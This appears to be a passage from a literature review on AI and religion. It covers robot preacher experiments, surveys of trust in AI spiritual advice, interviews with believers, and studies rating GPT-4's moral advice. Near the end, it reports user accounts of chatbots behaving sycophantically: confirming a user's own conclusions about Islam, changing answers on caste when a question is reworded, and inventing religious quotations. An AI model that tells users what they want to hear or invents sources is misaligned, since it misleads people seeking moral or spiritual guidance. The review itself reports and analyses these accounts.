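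The gap in giving can also be expressed as an odds ratio. If 80 percent of people give, the odds of giving are 80 to 20, or 4. If 68 percent give, the odds are 68 to 32, or about 2.1. The odds in Mindar's audience were therefore about half those in the human preacher's audience, with an odds ratio of 0.52 in the researchers' analysis.

The researchers did not randomly assign visitors to a building, and the two audiences already differed. In Mindar's audience, 39 percent believed in God, compared with 62 percent of the human preacher's. When the researchers adjusted for belief in God, views of God, belief in karma and earlier donations, the odds ratio barely changed, to 0.56. But they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. People who choose a robot and a light show over a monk may be sightseers with little attachment to the temple, and a question about God is a poor measure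 of that attachment among Japanese Buddhists.

The figures on earlier donations also conflict. The researchers report that 64 percent of the whole sample had already given money during their visit, but give figures of 26 percent for those who heard Mindar and 44 percent for those who heard the human preacher. The group figures would fit the total if they were the shares who had not yet given, in which case a larger share of Mindar's audience had given before the survey. Adjusting for earlier donations made little difference to the main result, so the error, if it is one, probably does not matter much.

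The sermons also differed, since Mindar's was recorded and had sound and video effects, while the human preachers varied theirs and used no effects. Visitors might have given less because they found Mindar's sermon dull, or because a temple that can afford an android does not seem to need money. To check the second possibility, Jackson and colleagues asked 100 people online to read a description of the temple, which mentioned Mindar for about half of them. Mentioning Mindar made no clear difference to how wealthy the temple or how hard-working its monks seemed. Sitting in front of the android might still make a stronger impression than reading about it.

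The gap in giving depended on what visitors thought of human preachers. Among those who rated the human preacher highly, the odds of giving were less than a quarter as high after watching Mindar, while there was almost no gap among those who gave the human a low rating. How credible visitors found Mindar made no detectable difference.

This pattern suggests that a human preacher inspires people who already respect preachers, and that Mindar does not. If that is right, the temple misses a benefit by using the robot but loses nothing it had before. The paper's title, *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, implies a loss. None of the three studies included a group that heard no sermon, so they cannot show whether the machine lowered commitment or the human raised it.

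### Pepper in a Taoist temple

The second study used random assignment and a single sermon. In a Taoist temple in Singapore, a robot preached on some days and a human on others, and both recited passages from chapters 1 and 8 of the *Tao Te Ching*, Taoism's central scripture. Neuroscience News' *Robo-Religion* identifies the robot as Pepper, the model that had chanted sutras in Japan. Over two weeks, 239 visitors took part. The researchers had hoped for 400, but pandemic rules allowed only five people in the temple at a time.

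Visitors rated Pepper 1.15 points less credible than the human on the five-point scale, a much wider gap than in Kyoto. They also rated the temple 0.80 points lower on days when it used the robot. Each visitor received 5 Singapore dollars (about $3.70) and could donate any part of it. Donations were about 27 percent lower on robot days. Visitors were also slightly less willing to pass on the sermon's message, but that result was barely statistically significant.

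The researchers also asked visitors to hand out flyers for the temple. Their Scientific American article, *The In-Credible Robot Priest and the Limits of Robot Workers*, reports that 30 percent agreed after hearing the human and 18 percent after hearing the robot. The odds of agreeing were therefore 0.43 (30 to 70) for the human and 0.22 (18 to 82) for the robot, so the odds ratio of robot to human was about 0.51.

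The journal article gives an odds ratio of 0.73 for the flyers, which is almost certainly a mistake. In the type of regression the researchers used, the odds ratio is *e* raised to the power of the coefficient. The coefficient for the flyers is −0.65, which gives 0.52, close to the figure from the percentages. The coefficient for donations is −0.32, which gives 0.73, so someone probably copied the donation result into the flyer line. With the correct figure, the robot's effect on flyers is larger than the printed odds ratio implies.

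Assigning days at random is weaker than assigning people at random. The study lasted two weeks, so the researchers randomly assigned only about 14 days to Pepper or the human. They say the days did not differ meaningfully, for example between weekends and weekdays, but a few generous families on one human day could still affect the result. Their analysis also treated all visitors as independent, which overstates certainty if people who come on the same day tend to be alike. If about 17 people took part each day and 5 percent of the variation in their answers came from the day, the margins of error would be about a third wider than published. The results for credibility and donations would easily remain statistically significant, but those for flyers and for sharing the message would not.

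The temple's loss of credibility matters for clergy who plan to use machines. Jackson and colleagues found that visitors' ratings of the temple were unrelated to their ratings of the preacher after controlling for which preacher they had heard. Visitors seem to have rated the temple lower for using a robot at all, even if they did not mind the robot itself. Cheong expects machines that refer questions to scholars to strengthen the clergy's credibility. Both could be right, because Pepper replaced a human preacher, while Cheong is discussing machines that direct people back to human authorities.

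### One sermon with two labels

Pepper and the human recited the same words, but they had different voices, faces and gestures. The third study removed these differences by using a written text. The researchers recruited Americans online, looking for Christians, and analysed answers from 274 people. All read the same short sermon, which declares that all power belongs to God. The researchers told some that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had generated it, but Jackson had written it himself so that nobody could find it on the internet.

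On a scale from 1 to 10, readers rated the author's credibility at 7.55 when the sermon was attributed to a preacher and 4.40 when it was attributed to an AI. They then imagined hearing the sermon at their own place of worship and rated how committed they would feel, including whether they would consider giving money to their church. Commitment averaged 6.41 for the sermon attributed to the preacher and 5.41 for the one attributed to the AI. The attribution therefore changed credibility ratings about three times as much as it changed imagined commitment.

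Jackson and colleagues explain the result by how much of a mind readers perceived in the author. Readers rated how capable the author was of thinking and planning, and of feeling hunger and thirst. The human averaged 8.57 and the AI 3.28. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for the whole gap in credibility, and lower credibility was associated with lower commitment.

The model is weak evidence for that explanation. Anyone who believes a human wrote a sermon also believes the author gets hungry, so the ratings of mind largely reflect whether the sermon was labelled as human or AI. Readers who disliked the idea of an AI sermon may have rated the AI lower on every measure. The supposed AI also scored much lower on likability, which was associated with commitment in the same way as credibility was.

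Differences among people who judged the same machine are more informative. Readers who thought of AI as more humanlike found the AI author more credible and reported more commitment after reading its sermon. In Singapore, the gap between Pepper and the human was 0.84 points among visitors who attributed more mind to robots and 1.48 among those who attributed less. People who see more mind in machines may simply like robots, so the pattern doesn't prove that perceived mind causes credibility, but it fits the theory better than most alternatives.

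Readers held the AI and its human trainer about equally responsible for the sermon, and they rated the trainer nearly as credible as the mentor of the supposed human preacher. Jackson and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined the trainer as a religious leader. If so, the trainer's credibility did not make the AI credible to them.

### What the credibility scale can miss

People can give a machine preacher a low score on this scale and still accept its guidance. One of the four statements in Kyoto was that the preacher believes the message of the sermon. A visitor who thought Mindar gave excellent advice would still have to disagree with that statement unless she thought robots have beliefs.

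The statement about belief could in principle explain the whole gap in Kyoto. Suppose visitors gave the human 3.5 on all four statements, and gave Mindar 2 for belief and 3.5 on the other three. The human would average 3.5 and Mindar 3.125, almost exactly the real scores. Visitors would then have considered Mindar just as good a role model as the human. The article gives only the averages, but the data are public, so anyone could check how much of the gap comes from this statement.

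| Machine preacher | Scale | Human's credibility | Machine's credibility | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindar in Kyoto | 1 to 5 | 3.51 | 3.12 | 3 |
| Pepper in Singapore | 1 to 5 | About 3.0 | About 1.8 | 3 |
| Supposed AI author, online | 1 to 10 | 7.55 | 4.40 | 5.5 |

The Singapore scores in the table are estimates based on the overall average (2.42) and the gap between the two preachers. Only Mindar scored above the midpoint, so visitors to Kōdaiji mildly approved of it on average. Mindar may have scored higher than Pepper because it was designed as the bodhisattva Kannon, while Pepper is a general-purpose robot. But the studies also differed in country and religion, and visitors in Kyoto rated both preachers while participants in Singapore rated only the one they had heard.

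The sermons were also a poor test of moral authority because they contained few instructions on how to act. Mindar explained a sutra about emptiness, Pepper recited verses about the Tao, and the online sermon praised God's power. The researchers did not ask whether people believed the sermon or would live differently because of it. They suggest studying whether people absorb the moral values that robots preach.

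Donating to a temple is one sign of commitment to it, but people can donate without accepting its teaching, or accept it without donating. In Singapore, people who donated more were only slightly more likely to take flyers or to say they would pass on the message (correlations of 0.16 and 0.13). The donation results still matter to a temple worried about its income.

In Scientific American, the researchers go well beyond their data when they argue that robot priests "will never outperform humans" and that the same lack of credibility could limit robot teachers, journalists and politicians. Studies of two robots and one fictitious AI author cannot support a claim about every future machine. The researchers also expect people to trust human professionals who use AI for help, but none of the three studies tested this.

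### Labels on sermons and other writing

No one appears to have published a replication of any of the three studies. No one has run an equivalent test for blessings either, since the follow-up to the Wittenberg blessing robot compared versions of the robot with each other, not with a minister. Newer research mostly uses secular texts and varies whether they are labeled as written by a human or a machine.

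That research often finds that people respond less favourably to a message when they think it comes from AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which people found an argument less persuasive when it was attributed to an "AI expert" rather than a human expert. In other experiments it covers, people rated AI-written advertising and advocacy above human writing when they did not know the source. Once they knew, they judged the same text more favourably if they thought a human had written it.

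Some readers think less of a text when they learn that AI helped to write it, and their reasons resemble the complaints about the ChatGPT service in Fürth. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) analysed how readers' opinions changed after this disclosure. One reader thought a text was well written but felt that it "lacked a soul" after being told that AI had contributed only 20 percent of it. Another, who had read a letter of encouragement, wanted a few words in the writer's own voice. The researchers counted 71 comments about lost sincerity or human touch and 144 that questioned the author's credibility or expertise. These comments explain why some readers thought less of a text, but they do not show how large the average change was.

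The penalty is not universal. Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) found in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* that people considered human and AI-generated content about equally credible, whichever interface displayed it, and rated the AI's writing as clearer and more engaging. A reader who wants information may not care whether its author is sincere, but a grieving person reading a letter of comfort probably does. Sermons often contain both, so the size of the penalty may depend on which one a listener came for.

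Some clergy have tried informal versions of these experiments. Rachael Keefe, a pastor in Minneapolis, published a short essay for her congregation about mental health during the holidays and revealed at the end that ChatGPT had written it (Fortune, 2023). A church could turn this into a proper experiment by telling half its members that ChatGPT wrote the essay before they read it, and the other half only after they had rated it.

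Many churchgoers would accept a more limited use of AI. Christianity Today (2026) reports that 44 percent of American Protestant churchgoers see nothing wrong with a pastor using AI to prepare a sermon, while 43 percent disagree. According to Acts Social, the survey was conducted online with 1,200 people in September 2025. Those who attended most often were somewhat less accepting than those who came one to three times a month (42 percent against 48 percent). This roughly fits the Kyoto results, in which the people who thought most highly of human preachers responded worst to Mindar. But the survey asked about AI only as an aid to a pastor, so a believing human would still preach the sermon.

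A machine's lack of humanity can be an advantage when people are alone. Participants in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) saw AI as a private and impartial helper because it was outside their social circle and could guide them without affecting how others saw them. Several doubted its impartiality, and one feared that debating with it could place the system "between the user and God". The study did not compare the AI with a human helper, but it suggests one reason someone might dislike a robot preacher and still consult a chatbot at home.

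### Automation and religious decline

Robots might weaken religion even if they don't preach. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, argue that people have long turned to religion for practical help, such as curing an illness or predicting the weather. If machines seem able to solve such problems, people may feel less need for God. The researchers think AI has a stronger effect than earlier technology because people attribute almost supernatural powers to it.

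The researchers first compared 68 countries between 2006 and 2019. In countries with many industrial robots, the share of people who called religion an important part of daily life fell by about 3 percent per decade, while it barely changed in countries with few robots. The pattern remained after they allowed for national wealth, population, and access to phones and electricity. They found a similar pattern across 110 American metropolitan areas.

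*Exposure to automation explains religious declines* also studied individuals. In a New Zealand survey that ran from 2009 to 2020, people whose jobs involved more exposure to AI were less likely to believe in God. But the paper measured this exposure by how important programming is to an occupation, so a web developer in 2009 counted as highly exposed to AI. When the researchers tracked changes within the same person, the odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 would mean no link. At a food manufacturer in Indonesia, employees who used AI more at work reported less religious feeling and activity a week later, even after the researchers controlled for how religious the employees had been at the start.

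In the only experiment in the main article, 1,371 people read about three advances in either AI or science. The AI group read about ChatGPT, for example, while the science group read about how the brain produces sign language. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much the reading strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. The AI group scored 0.71 points lower than the science group.

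The researchers describe this as a decrease in religious conviction, but a low score may only mean that the reading did not strengthen it. One of the science texts explained photosynthesis, and its AI counterpart was about internet-connected devices in farming. A believer can easily see God's work in photosynthesis, so she might score lower after reading about the devices without losing any faith.

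These findings do not confirm the ones about robot preachers. A robot that welds car doors is not presented as a credible source on religion, and the proposed explanation for the decline is that people need less practical help from God. The researchers note that religion might survive as a source of moral guidance because people tend to dislike machines making moral decisions.

Findings on how believers see AI are mixed. The same project found that religious people view automation less favourably than nonreligious people do. In two American surveys, however, Zheng found that more religious people were more open to moral advice from AI. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes experiments in which researchers prompted half of the participants to think about God, for instance by playing religious music in a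 dental clinic's waiting room. This made people more willing to accept AI recommendations on matters such as dental treatments and financial products. A believer could, without contradiction, dislike automation in general and object to a robot in her church but still accept a chatbot's dental advice.

### How the theories' predictions fared

Henrich's theory that sacrifices make a teacher credible predicts most of what happened in the temples. Machines did worse than humans on matters that listeners cannot check, even when a temple had approved the machines. The theory also predicts a smaller gap when the human preacher seems uncommitted, and in Kyoto the gap in donations almost disappeared among visitors who rated the human preacher poorly. But the researchers did not vary what the preachers had sacrificed. Telling half of an audience that the human preacher fasts and lives in poverty would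 test the theory more directly. The theory's other prediction, that the gap should be small for practical advice, remains untested because the machines only gave sermons.

If machines fail mainly because they seem mindless, people who think they have minds should find them nearly as credible as humans. In Singapore, greater perceived mind narrowed the credibility gap by over 40 percent but did not close it. The rest of the gap could exist because a robot has nothing to lose, or because even people who think robots can plan and feel think humans do so more fully.

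Weber's charisma of office implies that a machine will have more authority after a religious body has installed it. Mindar's higher score fits this idea, since Kōdaiji had given it a sacred identity, but Mindar differed from Pepper in too many other ways for the comparison to provide much evidence. The Singapore result suggests that installing a machine can also reduce the authority of the institution that vouches for it, a problem Weber's theory does not address.

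Another prediction was that people who distrust clergy would be more willing to follow a machine, because it seems objective. Visitors to Kōdaiji who had a low opinion of the human preacher donated about as often after Mindar's sermon as after the human's, so they showed no preference for Mindar. Donations are a poor test of this prediction, though, because someone who distrusts monks has little reason to give money to their temple, whoever preaches.

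The remaining predictions concern what happens over time. Readers rated the AI author almost four points less charismatic than the human on a ten-point scale. But Weber's charismatic leaders prove themselves through repeated success, which nobody can judge from one paragraph. Gladden expects obedience to grow through many small acts, and Cheong expects users to act on a chatbot's referrals to clergy. Testing either prediction would require a machine that people consult repeatedly about their own lives.

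## Surveys and interviews on trust in AI spiritual guidance

Pollsters have asked Americans how much they would trust spiritual advice from AI, and researchers have asked believers in Bangladesh and South Korea what they would want from AI and what they would refuse.

The most widely reported figures come from Barna Group, a Christian research firm, working with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches. Barna surveyed 1,514 US adults online in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors in December. It set quotas for the adults by age, gender, race, region, education and income, and for the pastors by church size, denomination and region, so that each sample matched the population it was drawn from.

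### Trust and worry in the Barna surveys

Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) reports that 30 percent of adults agree that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as advice from a pastor. Among practising Christians, 34 percent agree and 60 percent disagree. Christianity Daily reports that 29 percent of non-practising Christians and 27 percent of non-Christians agree, and that these figures include people who agree either "somewhat" or "strongly".

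Younger adults are more likely to agree, with 39 percent of Generation Z and at least 40 percent of Millennials doing so, compared with 30 percent of all adults. If those two generations make up about 45 percent of adults, at most about one in five older adults agrees.

Barna also asked how much people would trust AI's advice in various parts of life, what worried them about it, and how it should handle Bible passages that scholars dispute.

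| Answer | Practising Christians | Protestant pastors |
|---|---|---|
| Would trust AI with growing spiritually | 48% | 12% |
| Would trust AI with having meaning or purpose | 54% | 6% |
| Would trust AI with building relationships | 53% | 8% |
| Worry that AI will misinterpret scripture | 83% | 94% |
| Worry that AI will act as a replacement for God | 65% | 79% |
| Worry that AI will replace pastors or spiritual leaders | 72% | 63% |
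| On a disputed passage, AI should explain the main readings without choosing | 26% | 60% |
| AI should say which reading is best | 26% | 10% |
| AI should give only the most widely accepted reading | About 20% | About 5% |
| AI should not interpret such passages | 19% | 9% |

Among practising Christians, 48 percent would trust AI with their spiritual growth and 83 percent worry that it will misinterpret scripture. At least 31 percent must therefore do both, which is nearly two-thirds of those who would trust it.

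The combination need not be a contradiction, though Barna's vice president of research, Daniel Copeland, calls it "genuinely confounding". A woman may be confident that she would notice a bad answer and still worry about her teenage son. Among practising Christians, 73 percent worry that people will lose their faith because of AI, one of the most common worries in the group, and some of them may be thinking of other people.

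Practising Christians trust AI less with spiritual growth than with financial stability (61 percent) or health (56 percent). The differences are modest, so their answers may reflect their general attitude to AI as much as their view of its religious competence.

Pastors are far more doubtful across all these subjects. Professional rivalry probably isn't the main reason, since pastors are less likely than practising Christians to worry about AI replacing pastors. Asked about their feelings towards AI, 71 percent of pastors chose "cautious" and 52 percent said they were curious, according to Business Wire.

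### Two figures for Millennials

Barna has published two different figures for the share of Millennials who consider AI's spiritual advice as trustworthy as a pastor's. In February 2026, its *Insights on Tech, Media and Faith in 2026* (2026) reported that two in five members of Generation Z and Millennials held this view. Blair (2026), in *A third of Christians trust spiritual advice from AI*, gave the exact shares as 39 percent of Generation Z and 40 percent of Millennials. In May, Barna put Millennials at 44 percent and left Generation Z at 39. Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* presented the May figures under the heading "AI Trustworthiness is Growing".

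Both releases used the November 2025 survey, so the difference between their figures cannot be due to growth or to chance differences between samples. Neither release explains it. Barna may have weighted the answers differently or changed which birth years count as Millennial, or one figure may be a mistake. The age pattern holds with either figure.

Barna would need to have asked the same question before to show that AI is "becoming" a spiritual authority, but its 2023 survey with Gloo asked about something else. Baptist Standard's *Barna* reports that 22 percent of Christians then said AI was good for the church, while 51 percent said the church and AI should never intersect. A person could object to AI in church and still ask a chatbot about a psalm, so comparing the two surveys does not show whether people changed their minds.

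### What agreement can mean

The 30 percent of Americans who agree that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's are comparing the two, so this figure doesn't measure how many Americans trust AI. Suppose three people rate their trust in each source out of 10. Ana gives both 8. Ben, who left his church after a scandal, gives both 2. Carla gives pastors 9 and AI 7. Ana and Ben should agree with the statement and Carla should disagree, although she trusts AI far more than Ben does. The 27 percent of non-Christians who agree may include many people like Ben.

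Low trust in pastors is less likely to explain agreement among practising Christians, but they may be agreeing only in the abstract, because the statement does not specify a pastor, a chatbot or a problem. A man might agree while thinking of questions about the Bible, but still go to his pastor about his failing marriage. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster offers. Barna could reduce these problems by asking people to rate AI and their own pastor separately, and to describe the last time they took advice from either.

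Some believers seem to regard AI as a useful but lesser adviser. Among practising Christians, 48 percent would trust it with their spiritual growth, but only 34 percent consider its advice as trustworthy as a pastor's. At least 14 percent would therefore trust AI with their spiritual growth without considering its advice as trustworthy as a pastor's.

The question about disputed passages comes closer to measuring deference. Mbah reports in *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* that about 46 percent of practising Christians and 15 percent of pastors want AI either to name the best reading or to give only the most accepted one. Pastors are trained to choose between competing readings, while a churchgoer who sees several may have no way to decide.

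When AI is uncertain, both practising Christians and pastors most often want it to show several readings side by side. The next choice for practising Christians is a caveat or disclaimer (21 percent), while 32 percent of pastors want AI to cite the scholars who disagree. Copeland points out that readers can examine the disagreement if they have a citation, whereas with a caveat they learn only that it exists.

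The gaps between pastors and churchgoers are too large to be due to chance, but some smaller gaps may be. Barna's *How AI Is Shaping Bible Interpretation* reports margins of error of 2.0 points for adults and 2.8 for pastors. The usual formula, at 95 percent confidence, gives about 2.5 and 4.7, and it assumes a random sample, whereas this was an online survey with quotas. If Barna reached about 400 practising and 400 non-practising Christians, the margin of error on the difference between them would be more than 6 points, which is larger than the actual difference of 5 points (34 percent against 29).

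### The sponsor's interest

Gloo has a commercial interest in how churches respond to these findings. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* describes Gloo as partly an AI company, whose products help churches automate email, manage membership and write social media posts. The company says it serves more than 140,000 faith, ministry and nonprofit leaders and also sells marketing and donor services. It invested in Barna in 2025, according to DW's *Fact check*.

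Barna says that its findings are independent of its sponsors, and it published respondents' worries about AI as well as their trust in it. Sponsorship is more likely to affect which questions a pollster asks and which answers get headlined than the answers themselves. Gloo's May press release rounds 30 percent up to "one in three". It could as easily have led with the 60 percent of practising Christians who do not think AI's advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. A church has a reason to buy what Gloo calls its "values-aligned" AI if it believes that its members already consult AI and that its pastor is unprepared.

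### Other surveys and how often people ask

Surveys disagree about whether religious people are more open to AI than others. Barna found slightly more agreement among practising Christians, and Zheng's two American surveys found more openness to AI moral advice among the more religious. But a 2024 American Bible Society survey, reported by Christianity Today, found that people who were less involved in a religious community and read the Bible less were more hopeful about AI. The society suggests that AI could give people a place to start if they want to read the Bible but don't. Believers who know their minister well doubted that technology could replicate that relationship.

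The questions differ enough to explain some of the conflict. Someone who never reads the Bible may hope AI will help them start, without having a view on whether it equals a pastor. Religious commitment may also strengthen both favourable and unfavourable opinions of AI. In Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat*, 19 percent of practising Christians see AI as both a high opportunity and a high risk, compared with 10 percent of non-practising Christians and 7 percent of Americans with no faith. Copeland has called practising Christians "the most cautious" about AI as a spiritual tool, even though they were the group most likely to say its advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's.

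Saying in a survey that one trusts AI is also different from using it. Gloo's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority in Americans’ Lives, New Research Reveals* (2026) reports that roughly four in ten practising Christians say AI has helped them with prayer, Bible study or spiritual growth. That share includes anyone who looked up a verse once and anyone who asks for guidance every night. About 31 percent want their pastors' guidance on AI, but only 12 percent of pastors feel comfortable teaching about it.

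Clergy use AI too, mostly for preparation. In Barna's survey, 41 percent of pastors use it for Bible study. A separate survey of 594 pastors and church staff, reported by Christianity Daily, found that nearly two-thirds of those who prepare sermons use AI in writing them. Their most common tools were ChatGPT and Grammarly. Grammarly is best known for correcting grammar, so some of these preachers may have taken no advice about content.

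Spiritual and moral reliance on AI looks much rarer in conversation logs than in surveys. Sharma and colleagues found severe delegation of moral judgment in fewer than one in a thousand of the Claude conversations they analysed. Part of the difference is that delegating a judgment is narrower than asking for help, but surveys also count people, while logs count conversations. Suppose 100 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot in a month, and 40 of them ask one spiritual question each. A survey would correctly find that 40 percent had asked, while the logs would correctly show spiritual questions in 40 of 10,000 conversations, or 0.4 percent. Researchers would need to follow the same users over time to learn how much people depend on AI for guidance.

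### Why believers ask a machine

Surveys show what share of people trust AI spiritual guidance but little about why. Researchers have looked for the reasons in three groups, all too small or selective to show how common a view is.

For *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation*, Das, Kundu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 practising Hindus in Bangladesh over Zoom for about 40 minutes each. The ten men and five women were aged 25 to 63. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks, Facebook groups and community outreach, and chose people who already knew something about generative AI.

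For *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, eight Korean Christians kept a diary of their prayers for two weeks. The researchers used the diaries to design four imaginary AI tools, then showed illustrated descriptions to 21 Korean Christians, including five of the diary keepers. Nobody used a working version, so participants could only say how they expected to feel.

Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, analysed 5,370 Reddit posts, with comments, from 11 forums about AI, mental health and religion. They did not interview anyone and could not check whether the stories in the posts were true. They reworded quotations to protect the writers.

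People often liked being able to ask AI questions without being judged. One Hindu man told Das and colleagues that, by caste norms, he should not touch certain scriptures because he is not a Brahmin. He asks AI about their contents instead, which he calls "a loophole". He is unsure how accurate the answers are, but he can ask without worrying about ritual rules.

Korean Christians described a different kind of social pressure. One said his church community judges prayers by their length and wording. Another loses concentration if someone at church sees her cry. Such pressure helps explain why some participants welcomed the idea of a helper outside their social circle.

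These people mainly want privacy from those who know them. A chatbot's maker may still keep the conversation, and none of the reasons they gave suggests they had considered this.

Availability matters most to people with no good alternative nearby. A Buddhist on Reddit who wanted help with the Heart Sutra had no local teachers except a group he distrusted, and preferred AI to nothing. Huang and colleagues counted more than 20 similar discussions. Another user, who sees a therapist only every month or two, turns to AI in between. But chatbots do not always work. When Religion Unplugged asked one Christian chatbot why God lets bad things happen to good people, the chatbot returned an error message.

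Some people also want help connecting scripture to their lives. A 52-year-old Hindu woman who has not studied the scriptures asks AI for verses about office stress and family expectations. She described AI as a bridge to the teachings and did not treat it as a final authority.

None of these reasons requires granting the machine moral authority, but convenience can lead to reliance. One Christian on Reddit worried about turning to ChatGPT more than to God, because it helped at once when prayers seemed unanswered. Another user described a grieving friend who talked to ChatGPT for hours a day and had stopped their usual weekend visits to Buddhist centres. The user thought ChatGPT was helping in the short term but was unsure about the long term. These accounts fit Gladden's expectation of gradual obedience, though two anonymous stories cannot confirm it.

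### Where believers draw the line

Several Hindu participants accepted pictures of gods but objected to machines that speak as gods. One 29-year-old man thought that generated images could help devotees meditate, since worshippers should picture their chosen deity and many people cannot paint. He objected strongly to a video in which a deity talks to the viewer, or to a chatbot that claims Krishna will answer. In his view, a person encounters a deity after years of discipline, and a machine offers a poor imitation on demand. Henrich's theory concerns the sacrifices of teachers, but here the believer's own sacrifice gives the encounter its meaning, so a chatbot could not overcome his objection by seeming more sincere.

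A false teaching can also be harder to criticize when a god appears to speak it. Another man had seen videos in which Krishna gives romantic advice that is not in the Bhagavad Gita. He and his friends used to joke about invented quotations as "Instagram Gita", but now that Krishna appears to say the words himself, the man feels that he would be laughing at the god. Other participants described videos in which the goddess Lakshmi threatens bad luck to anyone who does not share them. Leaflets once carried similar threats, but without her face and voice.

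The man who welcomed images for meditation was troubled by one that showed Rama with very white skin, because the Ramayana describes him as dark. He feared that people who rarely read scripture would come to accept the altered version.

Hindu participants also distinguished explaining a text from guiding a person. One had tried a Gita chatbot and found its answers confident but generic. He pointed out that Krishna had known Arjuna through many lives before advising him in the Gita, whereas the chatbot had no information about his own struggles or intentions.

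The Korean Christians cared most about whether they or the AI did the reflecting. One diarist asked ChatGPT for a prayer but found the result unsatisfying because it "wrote everything about my situation for me". He preferred a Bible app that prompted him with questions. Another participant feared that using AI would turn prayer into seeking advice from something that is not God.

Participants' willingness to use the four designs did not follow these principles closely. The tool that asked probing questions about a prayer appealed to only 9 of the 21, the fewest of any design. One participant compared it to an interview with a very analytical person. The most popular design, which appealed to 14, would search a user's messages, photos and posts for things to be thankful for, although participants also said that the point of such a prayer is to find those things oneself. One man felt that the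 religious purpose made this monitoring less intrusive. With so few participants, the ranking could easily change, but it should caution advocates of Socratic assistants that a machine can feel intrusive even when it leaves the verdict to the user.

Most of the Muslims and Christians whose comments Huang and colleagues analysed were sceptical of chatbots on doctrine. One wrote that ChatGPT sounds convincing but often misstates Islamic rules on what is permitted and invents quotations. The Buddhists quoted were more favourable, perhaps because they wanted explanations of a text and not rulings. Errors are also hard to notice without prior knowledge. When a Bengali Hindu asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a local saint, it told her about the god Rama instead, a mistake she recognised but a newcomer might not.

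Several Reddit users complained that chatbots tell people what they want to hear. One reported that ChatGPT had "basically convinced" him that Islam contradicts itself, then noted that the chatbot seemed to be confirming his own conclusions. Some Hindu participants saw similar behaviour in answers about caste. AI first described caste as a matter of personal qualities and duties, but reproduced the idea that it is fixed by birth when the user reworded the question.

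People can ask a chatbot for guidance without feeling judged, but sycophancy makes its reassurance harder to trust. A man wondering whether he may stop speaking to his father will probably find it easier to ask a chatbot than his priest. If the chatbot reassures him, he cannot easily tell whether its answer is based on his reasons or on a tendency to agree with users.

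## Experiments on whether people follow AI moral advice

Experiments on AI moral advice have measured whether people think the advice is good, whether it changes how they see the problem, and whether they act on it. These outcomes can occur separately. A man who asks a chatbot whether he may stop speaking to his father could admire its answer but ignore it, or act on it while thinking it glib. AI does much better at giving advice that people rate highly than at changing what they do.

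### Rating the advice

*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with university students. Both explained why ten acts, such as robbing someone at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or were not wrong. The researchers kept the best answers from 68 students and the model's first answer to each question. They showed the paired answers to 286 American adults without mentioning AI.

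For each pair, participants said which answer was more intelligent, more trustworthy and so on, or that they had no preference. Scores ranged from −10, if the model won all ten pairs, to +10, if the students did. The average for intelligence was −2.96, meaning that the model won about three more pairs than the students. The averages for trustworthiness and virtue were −1.54 and −1.17, and there was no difference on compassion.

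When the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80 percent of participants identified that answer more than half the time. They were rather unwilling to ask AI for moral advice, averaging 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

These answers were explanations rather than advice. People already know that armed robbery is wrong, so participants were mainly judging how well each writer expressed a familiar view. The model's answers were also somewhat longer. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style.

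*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) used a later model, GPT-4o, and a stronger human comparison, Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times's advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a separate comparison, the model also did better than ordinary people, but only by small margins.

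For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) recruited business students and people online, along with four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics, who might notice flaws that untrained readers would miss. They used 20 of Appiah's columns published after GPT-4's release, and gave the model one sample of his writing to imitate. Readers who did not know the source rated Appiah's and GPT-4's advice about equally useful. When they had to choose, they preferred GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of them took part in that comparison, too few to rule out an even split.

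In their main study, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups.

| What participants saw | What they had to choose | Share of choices for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Whether to get advice from a human expert or an AI | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | Which advice was more useful | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | Which advice was more useful | 53.7% |

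The jump from 27 to 47 percent is hard to interpret because the question also changed. Someone can find the AI's answer more useful and still want a human to give it. The last two groups answered the same question, so the label itself lowered the AI's result by about seven percentage points. Much of the resistance therefore seems to be to the idea of consulting a machine, and less of it remains once people have read the advice.

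On four dilemmas, however, people were less likely to choose the AI after reading its answer. These were less emotional problems, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah had told readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's answers were abstract.

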